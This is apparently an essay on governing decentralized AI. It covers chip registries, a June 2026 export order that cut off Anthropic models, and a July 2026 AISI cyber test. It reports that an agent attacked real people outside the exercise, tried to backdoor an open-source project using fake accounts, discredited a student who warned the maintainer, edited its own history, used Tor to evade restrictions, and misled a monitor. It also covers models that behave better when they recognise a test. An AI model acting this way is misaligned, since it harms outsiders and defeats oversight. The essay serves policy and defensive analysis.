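Rahman expects that limiting internet speeds and monitoring traffic would fail, and recommends tracking chips instead. A training run split across sites needs more chips than a conventional one, so it is harder to keep out of a registry. Chips could also help confirm their location by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometers away. Rahman also recommends inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and registration rules that count a cluster's memory as well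 as its speed.

Open networks pose a different problem, which is establishing who is responsible for a model. The Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B projects recruited strangers in public, so a regulator could easily have learned about both. Registries would help find the contributors, but would not establish which of them was responsible.

Training thresholds also don't measure what happens after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer or makes many attempts. In Ansari's example, a model that answers immediately would need 10<sup>26</sup> training operations to gain a certain ability, but one that does more work on each answer might need only 10<sup>24</sup>, well below the EU's threshold.

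In *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025), internet governance scholar Milton Mueller objects to the whole approach, arguing that AI is a form of distributed computing and cannot be governed separately. AI uses the same kinds of chips, networks, data and software as other computing, so a rule broad enough to cover all of AI would have to cover much of the digital economy.

This objection is strongest for small models on ordinary computers. Training the largest models still takes rare and expensive chips, which regulators can count without controlling computing in general. Most of the control points in the table also don't depend on a definition of AI. A host can close an account used for fraud, whether the user is a person, a simple program or an agent. ICANN's rules on abusive domain names similarly apply to phishing and a few other specific harms.

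### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it or the more powerful Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and did not explain the security concern in detail. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

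Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. According to the crypto investment company Galaxy (2026), the government disagreed about how serious the problem was.

On June 26, Commerce let a group of trusted US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day. The order had taken effect within hours, but it also cut off all Fable 5 users for nearly three weeks, regardless of where they lived or how they used it.

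The legal basis for the order was disputed. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains that the Commerce Department had treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. In three earlier opinions, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

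In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress also asked Commerce for its evidence. They asked whether unrestricted models, including downloadable ones, had the same abilities, and whether the department had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

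Supporters of decentralized AI saw the order as proof that they were right. *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI*, published in The Defiant, reports that Bittensor's token, TAO, rose as much as 30 percent within 12 hours and about 39 percent over several days. By June 18 it had lost much of that gain and was up 11 percent for the week. Jake Brukhman, whose company invests in decentralized AI, said that people's access to AI depended on a few private companies and "the whim of the government".

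The price rise shows that traders expected more interest in these networks, but not that anyone moved their work to them. Galaxy, which may profit from such investments, attributed the rise largely to speculation. It pointed out that a user worried about losing access can download a model and run it privately, without a token or a network. Other investors doubted that decentralized projects could match the leading companies. One of them, Haseeb Qureshi, also worried about what would happen if they did, and said he did not want North Korea to have a model like Mythos.

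The order gives honest users a reason to prefer systems that are harder to switch off. If enough of them move to such systems, a future order will protect fewer people from a model that really is dangerous. A published standard and a quick appeal might reduce that risk. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical evidence. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) warns that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be able to use only private orders to single companies.

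### What governments can reach now

An order like the one to Anthropic needs a company that can carry it out. Pluralis could have done so during its 2026 run, and Covenant AI could at least have stopped running its project. SB 53 applies to developers and allows penalties of up to $1 million, but if no such company exists, it might be unclear who counts as the developer. A leaderless run might have programmers who wrote the software, validators who chose the updates, GPU owners who did the training and investors who paid them. A court might hold some of them responsible, though each could argue they did not control the result.

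The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress in June 2026, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to export-controlled technology. According to Mayer Brown, the bill suggests that lawmakers did not think the department already had this power. The bill could help regulate American cloud companies and rental markets that serve foreign customers. But if foreign GPU owners served foreign customers through a network with no operator, there might be no American company to regulate.

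Governments can also put duties on hosts, which exist whether or not the model has a developer. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Heim under which cloud companies would verify large customers and add up the chip time each one used. A warning would go out as a customer approached a legal threshold, and the company would not have to look at the customer's data or code. Hosts would have to share their totals to catch training runs split among them. Customers could still move to a country without such rules.

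If a network had no company behind it and its hosts refused to cooperate, investigators would have to contact the contributors one by one. A few investigators might have managed that for Covenant-72B, which had about two dozen active contributors, but not for a network of 100,000 home computers.

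## Where does the comparison with the internet break down?

Even if investigators could contact the owners of 100,000 computers, they would still have to know which computers were running something harmful. Internet operators can often answer such questions by comparing a claim with a record, and they can tolerate some mistakes. With AI models and agents, it is harder to check claims this way and harder to tolerate mistakes. In July 2026, an AI agent attacked a real software project through ordinary internet services, and the incident provides evidence on several of the differences.

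### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked agents to hack a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs.

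In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake accounts to press one of them to approve the change. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the change contained malware, and that the agent tried to discredit the student from another account. The agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

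The conditions made such behavior more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. The instructions did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but in others it overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. The public cannot buy the models in this configuration, so nine runs in 43 is not an estimate of how often agents do this in ordinary use. AISI had set the goal, but neither it nor Anthropic wanted the agent to attack strangers, so this was misalignment rather than misuse.

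Several checks familiar from routing, naming and email bear on the attack.

| Check | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Verifying which account sent a message | None, because the agent controlled the accounts it used |
| Identity checks before opening an account | Could have prevented the fake accounts, if the agent had no stolen identity to use |
| Distrust of accounts with no history | Would have weakened the fake supporters, but also honest newcomers |
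| Limiting which addresses the test machines could reach | Would have stopped the attack at its source |
| Monitoring outgoing traffic | Exposed the attack, but late |
| Examining the content | Stopped the change, because people read the code |

AISI's security team noticed the attack only when the agent used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub. Stopping all the runs then took about an hour. In later simulations, ordinary obstacles stopped some attacks. One run failed because the agent could not pass a captcha (a puzzle to keep programs from opening accounts) and the network blocked the port that mail servers use, a common defense against spam.

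### Harmful intent has no record

A router can reject a false route because a ROA records which network may announce the addresses, but no comparable record lists harmful code changes. The agent's proposal was a valid request from a valid account, and the danger was in what the code would do when run. Knowing what an agent did may not show whether it was harmful either, since breaking into a computer can be a crime or a paid job, depending on whether the owner agreed. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and much of that work uses the same skills as an attack.

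Asking the agent what it is doing is not a reliable substitute. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July attack in simulation, starting just before the agent submitted the malicious change. They edited the summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it was not asked and went on with the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

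Email filters show that a defense can work without a record of who intends harm. When a task is narrow, it's also possible to record what is permitted. AISI knew which machines belonged to the exercise, so it could have listed their addresses and blocked the rest. It has since tightened internet access, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. But an agent that shops or negotiates for its user has to deal with strangers, and a list of permitted addresses doesn't determine what the agent may do to those strangers.

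### When one success is too many

Email providers can tolerate failures because each one does little damage. Suppose attackers make N attempts, a filter stops a share f of them, and each success causes harm h. The expected harm is then

N × (1 − f) × h.

A filter that stops 99.9 percent of a million attempts lets 1,000 through. The table assumes that a spam message wastes five cents of the recipient's time and that a catastrophic attack costs $1 billion.

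| | Spam | Catastrophic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Successes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harm from each success | $0.05 | $1 billion |
| Expected harm | $50 | $1 trillion |

A million attempts at catastrophe is unrealistic, but even 100 attempts would mean an expected harm of $100 million and about a 9.5 percent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>). To keep the chance of any success in a million attempts below 1 percent, the filter could miss at most about one attempt in 100 million. Expected harm also understates the problem if a society could not recover from the harm, because improving the filter later would not undo it.

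Most misuse of AI is probably closer to spam. False invoices and phishing messages cause limited losses, and defenders can learn from the ones they miss. A catastrophic attack may also require many steps, each of which gives somebody a chance to stop it. If a second filter also stops 99.9 percent of attempts, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first filter's, only one of the million should get through both.

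### Separate operators, shared faults

Thousands of agents may have different owners but run the same model. Suppose three software projects each use an AI reviewer that misses 10 percent of malicious changes. If their mistakes are unrelated, an attacker who sends the same change to all three has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling every reviewer (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three reviewers run the same model and it misses the same changes each time, the chance is 1 in 10.

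Using models from different companies may not remove the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios and found that six of them sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, while none of the others exceeded 8 percent. The fault appeared in models from more than one company, but its frequency varied so much that the choice of model clearly mattered.

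The models also made similar errors of reasoning. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer in the July incident was real, all those whose answers they analyzed sometimes gave invalid reasons for calling the person simulated. One reason was that the project contained a file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use these assistants. Every clearly invalid reason favored concluding that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let a model finish its task, but they didn't have enough information about the training to test this.

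Shared faults are an old problem on the internet. Conficker spread through a flaw in Windows, and in 2025 one corrupted message made Arista routers in many networks reset their connections. A shared model can even be easier to repair, because a company that hosts it can change it for every customer at once, whereas the owners of old computers had to install Berkeley's fixes one machine at a time. This advantage disappears when operators run their own downloaded copies.

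Agents can also pass problems to one another. During the July test, an agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them, so runs that AISI had started separately were no longer independent.

Research on larger groups is mixed. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, cites Yee and Sharma's study of Moltbook, which had more than 770,000 registered agents. Only about 12 percent were active during the study, and their attempts to solve tasks together succeeded 6.7 percent of the time. Such poor cooperation limits both the good and the harm that agents can do. Ruan also cites work by Ying and colleagues in which deception became a dominant strategy among agents under competitive pressure and carried over to new situations.

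Harm can spread without any cooperation. One attack on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public market, involved 1,184 malicious skills, according to Ruan. The market had published about 10,700 skills, so the malicious ones made up about one in nine if that total includes them. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) cites experiments by Shapira and colleagues in which agents with lasting memory and tool access impersonated others and spread unsafe practices among themselves. These systems were centralized, so the failures did not depend on the lack of an owner, although an owner may be better placed to notice and reverse them.

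### Components that notice the check

Unlike a faulty router, an AI model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better during the test. Of Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3 percent of runs in the simulated scenarios, and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

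Recognizing a simulation may also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and a model that treats its targets as fictional may attack more readily than in real use. But models make such statements outside tests too. OpenAI reported them in 0.76 percent of its internal use, and Mythos 5 called a real maintainer simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behavior just because the model said the situation wasn't real.

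Internet attackers have always adapted, but a person usually had to notice the defense and respond. Conficker's creators released a new version about a month after defenders announced their coalition. The agent in the July test changed its approach during a single attempt. It rewrote its history when challenged and considered a new identity.

Some checks work even if the component being checked knows about them. Knowing that a router will reject a route doesn't help a hijacker, just as noticing a block doesn't help an agent that cannot get around it. Testers can also make their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test transcripts that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. The result is from April, and newer models may be better at telling the difference.

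### Copies that nobody can recall

A registrar can suspend a domain name it has already sold if a problem appears, but a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take back the copies people have downloaded. Hu and Rong cite a review in which Casper and colleagues concluded that the standard protections for closed models don't reliably control open ones. A user can remove a filter that runs alongside the model, and the developer can't monitor what people do on their own computers.

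Safety work on an open model therefore has to happen mostly before release. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for open protein models and left their other abilities largely intact, but that further training might undo the protection. Poisoned training data is also a risk, because every copy of the model would carry any hidden behavior it introduced.

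Copied AI models that nobody can recall are only partly a new problem. Nobody could recall the Conficker worm either, though defenders made its copies much less useful by cutting them off from their creators. Harmful AI agents also depend on hosts and other services that can refuse them. But the defenders' method worked because the worm had to get instructions from its creators, whereas a capable model can be useful to a criminal without any connection to its developer.

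### Writing the rules into protocols

Hu and Rong argue that these differences call for another kind of rule. Most laws impose duties on a person or company and set penalties for violations. To enforce them, the authorities must identify who is responsible, detect the violation, have jurisdiction and get that person or company to change the system. With decentralized AI, enforcement can fail at the first step because nobody is identifiable, or at the last because whoever is responsible no longer controls the system.

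Their example of lost control is Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide who paid whom. A court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison in 2024, but the program kept running. An AI agent could be similarly hard to stop if it ran on sealed hardware and paid its own bills. Hu and Rong say this has already happened with Spore.fun, an experiment whose agents issue their own tokens and had produced five generations of offspring.

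One proposal is to put rules into the protocols that leaderless AI systems depend on, so that a forbidden action fails instead of leading to punishment. In chess, nobody fines a player for moving a pawn backward, because it does not count as a move. A draft Ethereum standard called ERC-8183 applies this idea to agents that sell services. A program holds the customer's payment and releases it only after an evaluator confirms the work. The customer can also add a rule that rejects any agent whose reputation is too low, and the rule takes effect without a court or company having to find the agent's owner.

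Whoever writes such a protocol gains power over everyone who uses it, so Hu and Rong set four conditions:

- **Legitimacy:** the designers need some authorization for the power they exercise, which ordinary laws get from democratic institutions.
- **Contestability:** people must be able to challenge the rules and get them changed, even on a blockchain designed to resist changes.
- **Transparency:** the designers must explain the rules and their trade-offs in language people can understand, as well as publishing the code.
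- **Non-domination:** no designer, wealthy token holder or powerful operator may use control of the protocol arbitrarily.

MCP would have trouble meeting the last condition as long as contributors cannot remove its lead maintainers. The IETF comes closer, but its experience with BGPsec shows that a well-designed rule has no effect if operators don't adopt it.

A protocol can also enforce rules only on what it can detect. Under ERC-8183, a program can check that an evaluator approved the work, but the payment would still go through if the customer ordered a phishing page and chose a friendly evaluator. A rule based on reputation would be only as reliable as the ratings, and most raters in the related ERC-8004 system appear to be fake. The July agent did its damage through GitHub accounts and a file-transfer service, so a rule in an agent protocol might never have applied. Hu and Rong acknowledge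 that their approach reaches only agents that enter the protocol, and that agents may move to a more permissive one.

They propose directing laws at the smaller number of organizations that build the underlying systems, such as hardware makers and the developers who maintain blockchains. The Tornado Cash case also offers some support for using outside companies. Sanctions left its code untouched, but the number of transactions fell sharply because other companies complied. Similarly, receivers limited the harm from spam even though they could not shut down every sender.

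### Defenses that AI improves

AI can also help defenders inspect far more activity than people could read. After several of its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious.

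Faster detection would have helped in July. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that a lack of monitoring was the failure common to these incidents. AISI has since added live monitoring that can block actions beyond the scope of a test. On an open network, each operator could monitor its own agents this way, but operators who leave safety to others might not bother.

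An AI monitor can share the faults of the agent it watches. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's existing monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the agent's reasoning made the attack sound acceptable. A monitor that checked the agent's actions against a list of permitted targets would have been harder to mislead.
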